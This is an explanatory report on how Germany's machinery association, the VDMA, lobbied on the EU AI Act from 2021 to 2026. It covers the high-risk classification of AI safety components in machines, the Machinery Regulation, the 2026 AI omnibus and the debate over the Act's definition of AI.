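# The VDMA and the EU AI Act, 2021–2023: what Germany's machinery makers asked for

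## Who are the VDMA, and what did the EU propose in April 2021?

The VDMA (Verband Deutscher Maschinen- und Anlagenbau) is the trade association of Germany's mechanical and plant engineering companies, which build machine tools, pumps, packaging lines, robots and farm machinery. On 21 April 2021 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed a regulation on artificial intelligence, the AI Act. Some of its strictest rules covered software inside machines, and the VDMA pressed for changes until negotiators settled the text in December 2023. Its members already had to follow an EU safety law for machinery, so much of the argument was about how the two laws would fit together.

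### The association

The VDMA had 3,467 members in February 2022, according to its entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists (Bundestag, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2022). Later versions of the entry list 3,593 members a year later (Bundestag, 2023) and 3,659 at the end of 2025 (Bundestag, 2026). The trade magazine Computer & Automation gives a lower figure of around 3,300. In *Shaping tomorrow's mechanical and plant engineering together*, a page addressed to prospective members, the VDMA describes these companies as "primarily medium-sized". The industry as a whole accounts for around four million jobs in Europe, more than one million of them in Germany, and has a European turnover of about €800 billion, according to the VDMA's *Trade Association Textile Machinery*.

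Membership fees provided €65.3 million of the VDMA's €71.2 million income in 2021, according to its annual accounts, the *Geschäftsbericht 2021*. That year the association spent about €4.7 million on lobbying and counted between 141 and 150 employees as working on it, according to the Bundestag register. The VDMA declared 43 fields of interest, including pensions, shipping and farming, and its entry doesn't show how much of the money went to AI. Most of the employees probably spent only a small part of their time lobbying, since for 2025 the association named 116 people as lobbyists but reported the equivalent of just over 15 full-time posts.

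The European Office in Brussels is one of the two parts of the organisation that matter most for the AI Act. In VDMA's *European Office*, the association calls it a bridge between business and politics that warns member companies early about new EU rules and supplies officials and politicians with knowledge of the industry. Kai Peters of the European Office was the named contact on VDMA's *Vorschlag für ein EU-KI-Gesetz* (2021), a short factsheet dated 1 September 2021 on the proposal.

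The other is an expert group on machine learning, which has existed since 2017 and brings together members with experience of AI. VDMA's *Künstliche Intelligenz*, the association's web page on the subject, lists three tasks for the group: writing guides for machine builders, helping companies to exchange experience, and drafting political statements. The programme of VDMA's *Praxistag* (2023), a practice day on AI held that June, names Matthias Dietel of IBM Deutschland as the group's spokesman, so the group does not consist only of machine builders.

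### What machine builders use AI for

Most of this AI is machine learning, in which a program derives rules from recorded data instead of engineers writing every rule by hand. *Einsatzfelder KI im Produktionsumfeld* (2019), a study by the German applied research organisation Fraunhofer, sorts the uses of AI in manufacturing into maintenance, logistics and quality control.

In predictive maintenance, sensors record a machine's vibration, temperature or power consumption. With a technique called anomaly detection, a model learns the normal readings and raises an alarm when new ones drift from them, ideally well before a bearing fails. The pump maker KSB had a slot at the VDMA practice day to describe how it had taken anomaly detection from experiment to productive use.

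In visual quality control, a camera photographs each part as it leaves the machine, and a model trained on pictures of many sound and faulty parts picks out the faulty ones. A guide from the VDMA's Bavarian branch recommends this kind of image recognition to machine builders. Driverless machines are a harder case, because a vehicle that carries pallets through a factory hall, or a farm machine that works a field with nobody on board, has to navigate by itself and stop when someone steps in front of it.

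A wrong maintenance forecast reduces a factory's output, but a driverless vehicle that fails to recognise a person may injure or kill them. Engineers and lawyers call a part a safety component if its failure would endanger people. The standard example is the system that stops a robot when someone comes near. Machine-learning software is awkward in that role because people find it difficult to follow how an algorithm reached its solution, as the German standards body DIN explains in *What the AI Act means for companies*. In 2021, Germany's federal institute for occupational safety (BAuA) considered the matter unsettled, and its *Safe machines with – or despite – artificial intelligence* set the task of establishing in which cases, and by what criteria, AI may perform a machine's safety functions at all.

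It is unclear how many companies had got that far. The VDMA's figures for the period measure expectations more than use. In 2020, 64% of machine builders thought AI-based products or services would have a medium to very strong effect on their business model, according to the VDMA page, and 42% wanted to hire people for AI, according to the 2021 factsheet. VDMA's *Machine Learning* reports a more recent survey in which 43% of companies already used AI. The share was probably smaller in 2021, and AI in safety components was probably rarer still.

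### How a machine reaches the EU market

In the EU, the manufacturer of an ordinary machine takes responsibility for its safety, documents the basis for this, and remains responsible after selling it. No public authority approves the machine before the manufacturer sells it. Lawyers call this arrangement the New Legislative Framework (NLF), the EU's common model for product law.

The Machinery Directive (2006/42/EC) governed machines in 2021 and had applied since December 2009. It dates from the "New Approach", the forerunner of the NLF, and works in the same way as NLF laws. The European Parliament's *Revision of the Machinery Directive (REFIT)* explains that a machine, in the legal sense, is a set of joined components with at least one moving part and a drive that does not rely on human or animal effort. Lawnmowers, 3D printers, construction machinery and robots all qualify, and the Directive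 also covers safety components.

Suppose a company builds a robot cell, a fenced-off robot that loads workpieces into a lathe. It starts with the Directive's essential health and safety requirements, which state the aim but not the method. For example, moving parts must not injure anyone, but the Directive doesn't specify the height of the fence or the stopping time of the robot arm. The company can find such figures in harmonised standards, technical documents that the European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. If it follows a harmonised standard, authorities presume that its machine meets the requirements the standard covers. It may choose another solution, but it must then show for itself that the machine is similarly safe.

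Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows a product meets the legal requirements before it is sold. For most machines the manufacturer does this alone, by self-declaration, which the law calls internal control, or Module A. For a list of more dangerous machines, including certain presses and saws, the Directive provides for third-party certification, in which an outside testing organisation, called a notified body, examines the design or the manufacturer's quality system. The manufacturer of a listed machine can still declare conformity itself, without a notified body, if harmonised standards cover all the relevant requirements and it has followed them in full.

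The company then completes its technical file, which includes drawings, the risk assessment and test results. Once it has signed a declaration of conformity and affixed the CE mark, it may sell the cell anywhere in the EU. Market surveillance authorities can later ask for the file and order an unsafe machine off the market.

### The proposals of 21 April 2021

In February 2020 the European Commission published a White Paper on AI, together with a report on what AI, connected devices and robotics meant for safety and liability (Commission memorandum on the machinery proposal, reproduced by the law firm Taylor Wessing, 2022). In April 2021 it proposed two laws on the same day, one on AI and one on machinery.

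The AI Act was horizontal, meaning it applied across all sectors rather than to one kind of product. It covered software that met its definition of AI, which was a list of programming techniques in an annex. Its requirements depended on how much harm a given use could do, usually described as four levels of risk.

| Level | Examples in the 2021 proposal | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring by public authorities | Ban |
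| High | Software that ranks job applicants; AI in safety components of machines | Detailed requirements and conformity assessment before sale |
| Limited | Chatbots; artificially generated or manipulated images, sound and video | Duty to inform people that AI is involved |
| Minimal | All other AI, such as spam filters | No new duties, only voluntary codes of conduct |

The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) reprints Article 1 in a side-by-side comparison of the negotiating texts. The article lists three sets of rules, which are prohibitions, requirements for high-risk systems, and transparency rules. The fourth level, minimal risk, covers all other systems, and would normally include a model that forecasts when a pump needs new bearings.

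The Commission's draft placed most of the requirements for high-risk AI systems on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. The provider had to manage risks throughout the system's life and govern its data, using training, validation and testing data that were relevant, representative, free of errors and complete. Before selling the system, it had to draw up technical documentation. The system had to log events automatically so that investigators could later trace what had happened, and it had to meet requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Users had to receive instructions clear enough for them to interpret the output, and a person had to be able to oversee the system in operation and intervene or stop it. The provider also needed a quality management system, and after the sale it had to keep monitoring performance and report serious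 incidents. A factory that only used such a system had lighter duties, chiefly to follow the instructions and monitor how it ran.

Much of this would have looked familiar to a machine builder. *Industry calls on the EU legislators to respect NLF principles* (2023), a joint paper by industry bodies, describes the AI Act as building on the NLF's legal architecture and adapting some of its concepts to AI. The Act reuses essential requirements, harmonised standards, conformity assessment and the CE mark. If a product containing AI already needed a conformity assessment, the Commission wanted the manufacturer to cover the AI requirements in the same procedure. However, the harmonised standards for AI did not yet exist. In 2021 a maker of robot cells could look up a stopping distance, but no harmonised standard defined when a set of training images was complete.

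The second draft law was meant to replace the Machinery Directive and became the Machinery Regulation. The Commission chose a regulation because it applies directly in every member state, whereas each state had to write the directive into its own national law, and interpretations had diverged. The European Parliament summary lists the other problems that the Commission wanted to solve, including paper documentation and gaps in the rules for high-risk machines and for new risks from AI, connected devices and robotics. According to the summary, the AI Act would cover the safety risks of AI systems, and the machinery law would cover the safe integration of those systems into machines. This division is clear enough on paper, but the manufacturer of a machine with AI in its safety functions would still have to comply with both laws for the same product. *The interplay between the new Machinery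 Regulation and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a lawyers' analysis published by Technology's Legal Edge, lists AI among the main points where machinery safety law meets digital technology, alongside connected devices, cybersecurity and the relationship between people and machines.

### From proposal to law

Parliament and the Council, in which the member states' governments sit, both have to agree before a Commission proposal becomes law. They finished the machinery proposal first. On 15 December 2022, negotiators reached a provisional agreement that required third-party certification for only six categories of machinery. The Machinery Regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 29 June 2023 as Regulation (EU) 2023/1230.

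The AI Act took longer. JD Supra reports that public feedback on the proposal of 21 April 2021 closed on 6 August 2021 with 304 submissions. According to the Council of the European Union, the member states unanimously adopted the Council's negotiating position, its general approach, on 6 December 2022. Parliament voted on its own position on 14 June 2023, and the first trilogue, a closed negotiation between Parliament, Council and Commission, began straight after the vote. Three more followed in July and October, and at the last, on 24 October, negotiators agreed on the mechanism for classifying systems as high-risk. The fifth trilogue opened on 6 December 2023 and ended in political agreement two days later. Parliament and the Council formally adopted the AI Act in 2024, as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689.

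## Why did the VDMA object to classing AI in machines as high-risk?

The VDMA mainly objected that machinery law already covered the safety of machines with AI, so the AI Act would impose a second set of requirements on the same function. It also objected to the Commission fixing in advance which AI counted as high-risk, because machine builders are used to assessing the risks of each machine separately.

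### A robot that stops for people

The builder of the robot cell might want to replace part of the fence with a camera. A model trained on pictures of people would analyse the images and stop the arm when someone comes near. The builder would train the model itself and sell it only as part of the cell. Under the Machinery Directive, the builder could declare the cell's conformity without a notified body if it could show that the camera protected people well enough.

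The Commission's machinery proposal would have ended that. It kept every product on the Directive's list of more dangerous machines and added two entries, as Moritz explained in *Revision der EU-Maschinenrichtlinie* (2021), a set of slides giving the German labour ministry's view. Item 24 of the new Annex I was software ensuring safety functions, including AI systems. Item 25 was machinery with such AI built in, such as the robot cell. The proposal also ruled out self-declaration for everything on the list, even for manufacturers that had followed harmonised standards in full, so the builder would have had to bring in a notified body.

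Third-party certification under the machinery law then brought the vision system into the AI Act's high-risk class. Orgalim (2022), the association of Europe's technology industries, reprinted the Commission's wording of Article 6(1) beside its own amendments. An AI system was high-risk if it met two conditions:

- it served as a safety component of a product covered by certain EU product laws, or was itself such a product; and
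- the product had to undergo third-party conformity assessment under those laws.

The vision system is a safety component, and item 25 required outside assessment, so it met both conditions for high-risk classification. The classification did not depend on how reliable the model was or what else protected the worker.

The AI requirements would have formed part of the machinery procedure, so the builder would have gone through one assessment but had to follow two laws. Some of the AI requirements were also hard to meet. Orgalim objected, for example, that nobody can prove a data set is complete and free of errors. A builder can add pictures of people crouching or half hidden behind a pallet, but it can't show that the data set covers every posture.

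### The VDMA's case

In its factsheet of 1 September 2021, subtitled "Weniger wäre mehr" (less would be more), the VDMA did not reject the AI Act. It called uniform EU rules important for protecting fundamental rights and for Europe as a place to develop AI, and it endorsed principles such as good data management and appropriate transparency.

The VDMA called the lawmakers' top-down risk classification rigid and inefficient, and cited the "excessive" high-risk label for AI in machines as an example. It said the classification left no room for risk analyses and safety measures suited to the individual case. It argued that many applications would probably face unnecessarily strict rules, especially those already covered by existing laws, and that machine builders would have extra work. The VDMA also said the draft contained too many detailed provisions for a technology as varied and fast-moving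 as AI, and concluded that the draft did not yet balance protection with openness to innovation.

The VDMA's short factsheet gave no figure for the extra work and described no machine that the Act would have regulated without good reason. It used the word "excessive", but Article 6(1) covered AI that ensured a machine's safety, not the much more common models that forecast wear or sort out faulty parts. The VDMA had a better argument on safety functions, because the Machinery Directive already required the builder to assess and reduce the risk of a machine's arm hitting someone.

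Claus Oetter, the VDMA's managing director for software and digitalisation, said on the association's web page about AI that machines with AI are as safe as machines without it because they have to meet all the same safety requirements. A teaser on the page was blunter than the factsheet and said that AI in industry needed no further regulation for now.

Three months later, the VDMA's robotics arm, VDMA Robotics + Automation, went further by joining the International Federation of Robotics, EUnited Robotics and REInvest Robotics in a call to amend both proposals. The Italian news agency ANSA (2021) carried the release on 8 December 2021. According to Robotics and Automation News' *Proposed new European laws will cause 'severe damage' to industry*, the four organisations wanted lawmakers to limit the AI Act to essential human rights risks and to rely on self-declaration in both laws. They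 also asked for stricter enforcement of the existing machinery rules and a global framework.

Limiting the Act to human rights risks would probably have excluded the robot's vision system, since its failure threatens people's physical safety rather than, for example, their fair treatment in hiring. The September factsheet had asked only for a slimmer law. Patrick Schwarzkopf, who ran VDMA Robotics + Automation and was also a director of EUnited Robotics, said that compulsory certification would discourage companies from using AI and slow innovation. Because he held both posts, the four signatories were not fully independent of one another. Esben Østergaard of REInvest Robotics, who founded the robot maker Universal Robots, considered the current Directive sufficient and blamed poor enforcement. The release contains no evidence for either man's claim. However, the signatories could point to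 a recent draft report from Parliament's internal market committee, which proposed keeping self-declaration for machinery.

### Orgalim's narrower tests

Orgalim proposed replacement wording for Article 6 in its paper of 9 March 2022. Neither the factsheet nor the joint call did so. The amendments show what a narrower high-risk class could have looked like, though they are Orgalim's demands and not the VDMA's.

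Orgalim kept the condition of outside assessment and wanted to add two more. The AI system would have to be the product's *only* safety component and have "an evolving behaviour". A separate paragraph would have exempted systems that only make recommendations, if a person has to turn them into decisions.

The camera that stops the robot would not have qualified for the exemption, because it acts without waiting for a person. But the builder could have avoided the high-risk class by adding a second safety component, such as a light curtain, which stops the arm when someone breaks a beam. The builder could also have frozen the model before delivery, so that it arguably had no evolving behaviour.

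Orgalim justified the "only" test by arguing that other safeguards often reduce the risk, and that AI can itself make a machine safer by keeping the operator out of the danger zone. Both points are fair, but the test is too generous because designers can use AI to justify removing other safeguards. *Sichere Maschinen mit – oder trotz – künstlicher Intelligenz* (2021), by Mattiuzzo, Vock and colleagues, describes a die-casting plant where a simple learned model detects sensor and hardware faults and shuts the plant down, which allows the designer to leave out some of the backup in the safety system. People rely on the model even though it is not the only safety component.

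The exemption for recommendations is easier to defend. Mattiuzzo and colleagues, who worked for BAuA and for KAN, Germany's commission for occupational safety and standardisation, accepted a similar case under the Machinery Directive. Their example was a continuously learning system that sounds a warning when someone enters the danger zone of a large machine tool but does not intervene in the controls. They accepted it on the condition that the guards and sensors were already sufficient without the warning, a condition that Orgalim's paragraph lacks. They set aside the question of whether operators would grow careless.

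### Is a machine with AI as safe as one without?

Oetter was right that the same legal requirements apply, but a manufacturer may not be able to show that it has met them. Mattiuzzo and colleagues give several reasons why this is difficult for complex machine learning. The designers often can't explain, even afterwards, why their system behaved as it did. The training data are only a subset of all possible inputs, so nobody can rule out that a new input will lead to a wrong decision. The established methods also rest on the assumption that random faults occur only in hardware, while software fails only through systematic errors. Mattiuzzo and colleagues consider this untenable for most machine learning.

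They illustrate the consequences with a driverless vehicle that navigates by machine learning in an area people can enter. In one version, conventional sensors and a conventionally programmed speed control prevent collisions. The builder can assess the risk with proven methods, and the vehicle is compatible with the Machinery Directive. In the other version, a model that nobody can interpret adjusts the speed and continues to learn in operation. They conclude that this vehicle is not compatible with the Directive, because its builder can't assess the risk. It would become acceptable only if there were a recognised method for developing such software, someone could verify that it was as reliable as the safety function requires, and a check after every learning step ensured that the vehicle stayed within its limits.

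This partly supports the VDMA, because existing law already kept the most doubtful systems off the market. But it also weakens the case for self-declaration. A manufacturer that declares its own conformity also decides whether its evidence is good enough, and in 2021 there was no harmonised standard for learned safety functions to judge it against.

The trade unions wanted an outside body to make that judgement. In September 2022 the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) and industriAll Europe, which represents workers in mining, manufacturing and energy, wrote to the member states' negotiators on the machinery law. ETUC's *Letter to Deputy Permanent Representatives* complained that Parliament and the Council were cutting the types of machine that needed outside assessment from 25 to ten, and warned against the Council's own list, which the unions said included only three machines. Citing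 the Commission's impact assessment, they wrote that machines with AI had already injured workers. They did not say how many, or whether a notified body would have caught the faults.

The unions were more flexible on the definition of AI. They still strongly sympathised with the Commission's broad wording, which covered any AI system ensuring a safety function. But of the two texts under negotiation, they preferred the Council's, which covered systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches".

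The technical argument helps the unions less than one might expect. A notified body has no recognised test for a neural network either, so its certificate might have meant little in 2021, although, unlike the manufacturer, it would have had no financial interest in selling the machine. On balance, the difficulty of verification justifies demanding more evidence for learned safety functions, which was the purpose of the high-risk requirements. It is a weaker reason to certify every piece of safety software, as item 24 would have required.

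### The rules in the final laws

The Machinery Regulation of 2023 contains the Council's wording, which Gorenflos López (2025) quotes in *Regulierte Intelligenz*, a set of slides he presented as the VDMA's policy officer for technical regulation. Annex I now has two parts, and Part A lists the products that always require third-party certification. Item 5 covers separately sold safety components with self-evolving behaviour, and item 6 covers machines with such systems built in. Certification under item 6 covers only the machine's AI system. The manufacturer can submit a sample design for examination, have its whole quality system approved, or have each unit inspected.

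Article 6(1) of the AI Act kept its two conditions, so whether the robot's vision system is high-risk depends largely on whether it is self-evolving.

If the model continues to learn from what the camera sees in the factory, item 6 applies, so the builder needs a notified body and the AI system is high-risk. If the builder freezes the model before delivery, the answer is less certain. Recital 55 of the Machinery Regulation exempts software that can neither learn nor evolve and that only carries out certain automated functions. A frozen model no longer learns, but machine learning produced it. In September 2025, more than two years after the Regulation was published, Gorenflos López placed the two descriptions at opposite ends of a scale, said that all sorts of gradations between them were conceivable, and suggested tentatively that official guides might settle the matter.

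If the frozen model is exempt, the builder may declare the robot cell's conformity itself, and the AI Act's high-risk requirements do not apply. A failure would be just as dangerous to someone approaching the robot. Mattiuzzo and colleagues had pointed out that models which stop learning before delivery can also be hard to assess, so the law covers only part of the problem.

A frozen vision system sold as a separate product can fall under Part B of Annex I, which lists protective devices that detect people. Its manufacturer may avoid using a notified body by following harmonised standards that cover the relevant requirements. According to a UK government memorandum in the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), Article 6(1) includes products with this option. On that reading, the same model could be high-risk when sold separately but not when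 its maker builds it into a robot cell.

### The AI omnibus

The VDMA renewed its demand when the Commission reopened the AI Act. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments meant to simplify the Act. The package included no changes to the Machinery Regulation.

The VDMA wanted machinery to move from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products under the laws in Section A, alongside the product law. For products under the laws in Section B, such as aircraft, only a few articles of the Act apply, and the product law itself has to incorporate the requirements. According to Bundestag Lobbyregister's *AI Act* (2026), the VDMA insisted on the move for at least the Machinery Regulation in a position paper sent to the German labour and economy ministries on 22 April 2026. If lawmakers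 couldn't agree on a substantial simplification, it preferred to keep the original provisions, because a halfway solution might create even more confusion.

The VDMA also listed changes it would want if machinery stayed in Section A. Under one, the AI Act would not apply wherever a more specific product law covered the same risk. Another would limit the definition of a safety component to parts the product can function without, as in the Machinery Regulation. Hartmut Rauen, the VDMA's deputy executive director, called the omnibus the last chance to avert "burdensome double regulation". His reasoning, as in 2021, was that the law already strictly regulated machine safety, including the use of AI.

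ZVEI's *Q&A zur industriellen KI und Merger im AI Omnibus* (2026), a paper from Germany's electrical and digital industry association, cites Commission estimates of up to €319,000 in additional compliance costs for a single high-risk AI product, or between €23,850 and €40,400 if the company can build on existing tools such as its risk management system. ZVEI expected the true costs to be higher. Machine builders already have to assess risks and keep technical files, so the lower range is probably more relevant for many of them, though it is still a lot of money for a small firm with several products.

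On the night of 6 May 2026, negotiators reached a deal that moved machinery to Section B. DIGITALEUROPE, the digital industry's European association, welcomed a "major win" for manufacturers in its statement *AI omnibus* (2026) but regretted that medical devices had not received the same treatment. IndustriAll Europe called the deal a dangerous turning point and blamed industrial lobbying. The European Parliament (2026) adopted the text on 16 June, and the Council gave final approval by the end of the month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The text entered into force on 27 July.

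The VDMA got the AI requirements for machines moved into the Machinery Regulation, as it had asked, but it did not get an exemption. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Article 6(1) of the AI Act still determines which AI in machines is high-risk. The Commission must add requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation that provide a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, including rules on data, documentation, human oversight, quality management and the reporting of serious incidents. It must do this through delegated acts, which it adopts itself unless Parliament or the Council objects, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. A self-learning vision system therefore remains high-risk and still needs assessment by a notified body, but its builder will find the technical requirements in one law instead of two.

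The omnibus also changed the definition of a safety component, but did not add the VDMA's extra condition. The new definition excludes AI that serves only convenience, performance or quality control and does not affect safety. It includes AI whose failure would endanger health and safety, so it still covers the camera that stops the robot.

Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, present the ETUC's case against the change. They imagine a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes, with no record to show whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. They argue that machinery has no equivalent AI rules until the Commission acts, and that nobody knows how many of the safeguards the Commission's rules will keep. Their worry about the content of those rules is reasonable,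 but the delay comes mostly from a different part of the omnibus, which postponed the high-risk rules for AI in all regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. Those rules would not have applied to machinery before then even under Section A.

According to the UK memorandum, which draws on talks with manufacturers, relatively few machines are likely to meet the high-risk threshold at present. That weakens both the unions' fear of a large gap in protection and the industry's claim of a heavy burden, at least under the final wording, which focuses on self-evolving systems.

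In December 2026 the Machinery Directive still governs new robot cells. The Machinery Regulation, which requires certification for self-evolving safety systems, applies from 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). From then until the delegated acts apply, a builder whose vision system continues to learn will need a notified body but will not yet have to meet AI-specific requirements, such as those on training data. Once the machinery law includes those requirements, the builder may use harmonised standards under the AI Act to show conformity, if they have been published by then. Gorenflos López expected most of these standards to be at least a year late.

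## Did the law's definition of AI reach ordinary industrial software?

The requirements for AI in machines apply only to software that meets the AI Act's definition of an AI system. The definition in the Commission's 2021 proposal could have included programs that factories had run for decades. The final definition excludes most of them but is wider than the one German industry wanted.

### The definition in the 2021 proposal

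Article 3(1) of the proposal defined an AI system as software that met two conditions. Its developers had to have used at least one technique from Annex I, and it had to be able to generate outputs, "such as content, predictions, recommendations, or decisions", that influenced its environment in pursuit of objectives set by people. The annex, headed *Artificial Intelligence Techniques and Approaches*, listed three families:

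- machine learning, including deep learning;
- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, including knowledge bases, inference and deductive engines, symbolic reasoning and expert systems; and
- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods.

An expert system applies a specialist's knowledge, stored as if-then rules, to new cases. Optimisation methods look for the best of many possible solutions, such as the shortest route for a drill across a metal plate.

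Almost any useful program produces a recommendation or a decision, so the condition on outputs excluded little. The law's scope depended mostly on the list of techniques, which the Commission could have extended later to similar techniques.

### A controller and a control chart

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a rugged computer that controls a machine. Many times a second, it reads the sensors, runs a fixed program and switches motors and valves on or off. In the robot cell, an engineer might write a rule that cuts power to the arm whenever someone opens the gate in the fence. The controller never learns, and an engineer can read every rule it follows.

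The definition may have covered ordinary industrial software, because Annex I listed "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" and Article 3(1) included "decisions". Inference engines and expert systems, the annex's own examples, derive conclusions that nobody wrote down in advance, whereas a controller only carries out the engineer's conclusions. But the examples were not exhaustive, and a controller's program is plainly based on logic. Ireland shared industry's concern. Its comments in Hungary, Ireland and France's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), a Council working paper that collects the three governments' comments, warned that the broad definition could capture ordinary automated processes.

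A statistical process-control chart is even simpler. Suppose a lathe turns shafts with an average diameter of 20.00 mm and a standard deviation, a measure of how much the shafts vary, of 0.02 mm. Every hour a worker measures four shafts and the software plots their average. Averages vary less than single shafts, by a factor of the square root of the sample size, so their standard deviation is 0.02/√4 = 0.01 mm. The software raises an alarm when an average is more than three of these standard deviations from the mean, which is below 19.97 mm or above 20.03 mm. If the lathe is running normally and the diameters follow a normal distribution, this happens only about once in 370 samples, so an alarm is a good reason to check for a worn tool. The term "statistical approaches" in Annex I almost certainly covered the chart, and its alarm could count as a prediction or a recommendation.

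Software would not have faced strict requirements merely because it counted as AI. Stanford HAI's *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) describes the Commission's approach as a hybrid that combines a broad definition of AI with defined categories and use cases. A conveyor belt controller, for example, would normally have stayed outside the high-risk class.

The gate controller was more exposed because it performs a safety function. Classing it as AI would have made it high-risk by the same route as the robot's vision system. Even though the controller's rule is only one line long, the builder would have needed a notified body, automatic logs and a quality management system.

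The chart could have become high-risk by a less obvious route. ZVEI (2021) pointed out that the draft counted a part as a safety component if its failure endangered people "or property". A missed alarm can ruin a batch of shafts, so ZVEI argued that simple quality control and predictive maintenance could become high-risk. This would have applied only if the machine itself also needed third-party certification, as certain presses did but an ordinary lathe did not.

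### What the associations asked for

The VDMA left the definition of AI largely to others. Neither its September 2021 factsheet nor its June 2024 entry on the AI Act in the Bundestag Lobbyregister mentions the definition. The entry supports uniform EU rules and warns that the Act could unsettle smaller companies. The VDMA's managing director, Thilo Brodtmann, came closest to addressing the definition during the trilogue negotiations. According to Leuze Verlag's *Artificial intelligence law is needed*, he thought that, for mechanical engineering, "a technology-neutral design would have been necessary". He was not asking for any particular wording of Article 3(1), and may have meant that lawmakers should regulate dangers regardless of the technology behind them, which would fit the VDMA's view that machinery law was enough.

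In August 2021 ZVEI called the definition "much too broad" because it treated purely statistical applications like advanced machine learning. ZVEI said the annex made it impossible to tell AI from conventional tools, citing programmable logic controllers in machine safety and software that schedules hospital appointments. Seven months later Orgalim repeated this almost word for word, with the same examples, so the two papers are not independent evidence of a problem. "Impossible" was an exaggeration, since a court could have distinguished a controller from an expert system.

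Orgalim went further and wanted to delete the logic- and knowledge-based and statistical approaches from the definition, so that only machine learning remained. It argued that deductive systems had been in use since the 1960s without generating risks and biases.

For Article 3(1), Orgalim largely accepted a compromise text that the Council presidency had circulated on 29 November 2021. Under that text, an AI system had to receive data, infer how to achieve its objectives and generate outputs. Orgalim inserted an "and" to make clear that all three conditions had to apply. It also wanted the Commission to add new techniques to the annex only if their hazards, and not just their characteristics, resembled those of the techniques already listed.

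By 2023 the German associations were asking for a different test, based on learning. In their July 2023 paper *Kernforderungen zur EU-Regulierung Künstlicher Intelligenz*, the Federation of German Industries (BDI) and the German employers' confederation (BDA) wanted the definition to include only systems that continue to learn by themselves, and to leave out long-established industrial systems, for example in robotics. In its paper of 14 June 2023, ZVEI wanted a focus on machine learning, especially on systems that keep learning in operation and act autonomously.

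BDI asked for less when it wrote alone in September. Its *Towards innovation-open AI-regulation* (2023) proposed defining AI as a "machine-based system with learning capability" that operates with elements of autonomy, and stressed compatibility with the OECD's definition. A model that finished learning before delivery could arguably meet BDI's definition.

The July demand was far too narrow. It would have excluded models that are trained before release and do not change in use. That would have exempted the robot cell's camera system, but also most chatbots and much of the software that ranks job applicants, leaving much of the Act with nothing to regulate.

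The associations also differed over the word "modelling". ZVEI wanted the definition to focus on modelling approaches, among other things, while BDI wanted "modelling capabilities" removed from Parliament's explanatory text because the phrase fits many conventional programs.

### The case for a broad definition

The Commission wanted to keep the definition "as technology neutral and future proof as possible", an aim that ZVEI quoted and supported. Developers change their methods faster than legislators amend laws, so if the definition covered only machine learning, a new technique could fall outside it. A company might also avoid the Act's duties by choosing a different method for the same task.

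German industry accepted part of this argument. BDI's *EU rules for artificial intelligence*, its first reaction to the proposal, welcomed the "technology-open" approach and objected instead to the high-risk class. In June 2023 ZVEI wrote that Parliament's need to add rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, showed that regulation should be technology-neutral. In the same paper, ZVEI demanded that whole families of techniques be excluded by name, which is hard to reconcile with technology neutrality.

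Simple programs can also harm people. From 2016 to 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme wrongly demanded repayments from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients. It spread each person's annual income evenly over the year and compared the result with what they had reported each fortnight, which needed no machine learning. Orgalim's claim that deductive systems have a harmless record is therefore a poor reason to exempt rule-based software everywhere.

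The argument for a broad definition is weaker for machines, because engineers have proven methods for verifying fixed rules, such as those in the gate controller. This supports the industry's case for excluding PLCs and control charts, but not its attempt to exclude frozen models, which are much harder to verify.

Another way to protect ordinary software was to keep the definition broad and narrow the high-risk class. In 2023, *Industry calls on the EU legislators to respect NLF principles*, which Orgalim and the European machine tool association CECIMO signed, asked to limit the high-risk class in Article 6 to products with "evolving behaviour". ZVEI and BDI also wanted AI in a certified product to be high-risk only if it directly influenced the safety-relevant elements that made certification necessary. That would have kept a control chart built into a press out of the high-risk class without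 changing the definition of AI for every other sector.

### From a list of techniques to inference

| Text | What the system has to do | Techniques named in the article or annex |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | Generate outputs for objectives set by people | Machine learning; logic and knowledge; statistics, search and optimisation |
| Council presidency compromise, November 2021 | Receive data, infer how to achieve objectives, generate outputs | The same three families |
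| General approach, December 2022 | Operate with elements of autonomy, infer how to achieve objectives, produce outputs | Machine learning; logic and knowledge |
| Parliament's position, June 2023 | Operate with varying levels of autonomy and generate outputs | None |
| Final AI Act, 2024 | Operate with varying levels of autonomy and infer from its input how to generate outputs | None |

With its general approach, the Council wanted to separate AI from "simpler software systems", according to Futurium's *Council of EU*. It dropped the statistical family, so the control chart no longer risked being classed as AI. The logic- and knowledge-based family stayed, and WSGR Data Advisor's *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (2022) called the new definition only "slightly narrower". The Commission would have been able to specify what that family covered. But the Council also added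 a recital, an explanatory paragraph at the start of the law, under which software that only executes rules written by people was not AI, and this made the controller less likely to count as AI.

Parliament adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to The Decoder. Chambers' *The latest version of the Artificial Intelligence Act* says Parliament's definition took an entirely different approach from the earlier drafts and no longer named any techniques. ZVEI welcomed the removal of logic-based and statistical techniques but still found both Parliament's and the Council's texts too wide. BDI complained that Parliament's definition covered any computer program that produced any output.

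BDI better understood the effect of Parliament abolishing the annex's list of techniques. Under the Commission's draft, software had to use a listed technique to count as AI, so deleting "statistical approaches" from the annex would have excluded them. Without the list, software could count as AI whatever technique it used. Parliament put its own limits on the definition in recital 6, but BDI wanted them in the article because recitals are not legally binding.

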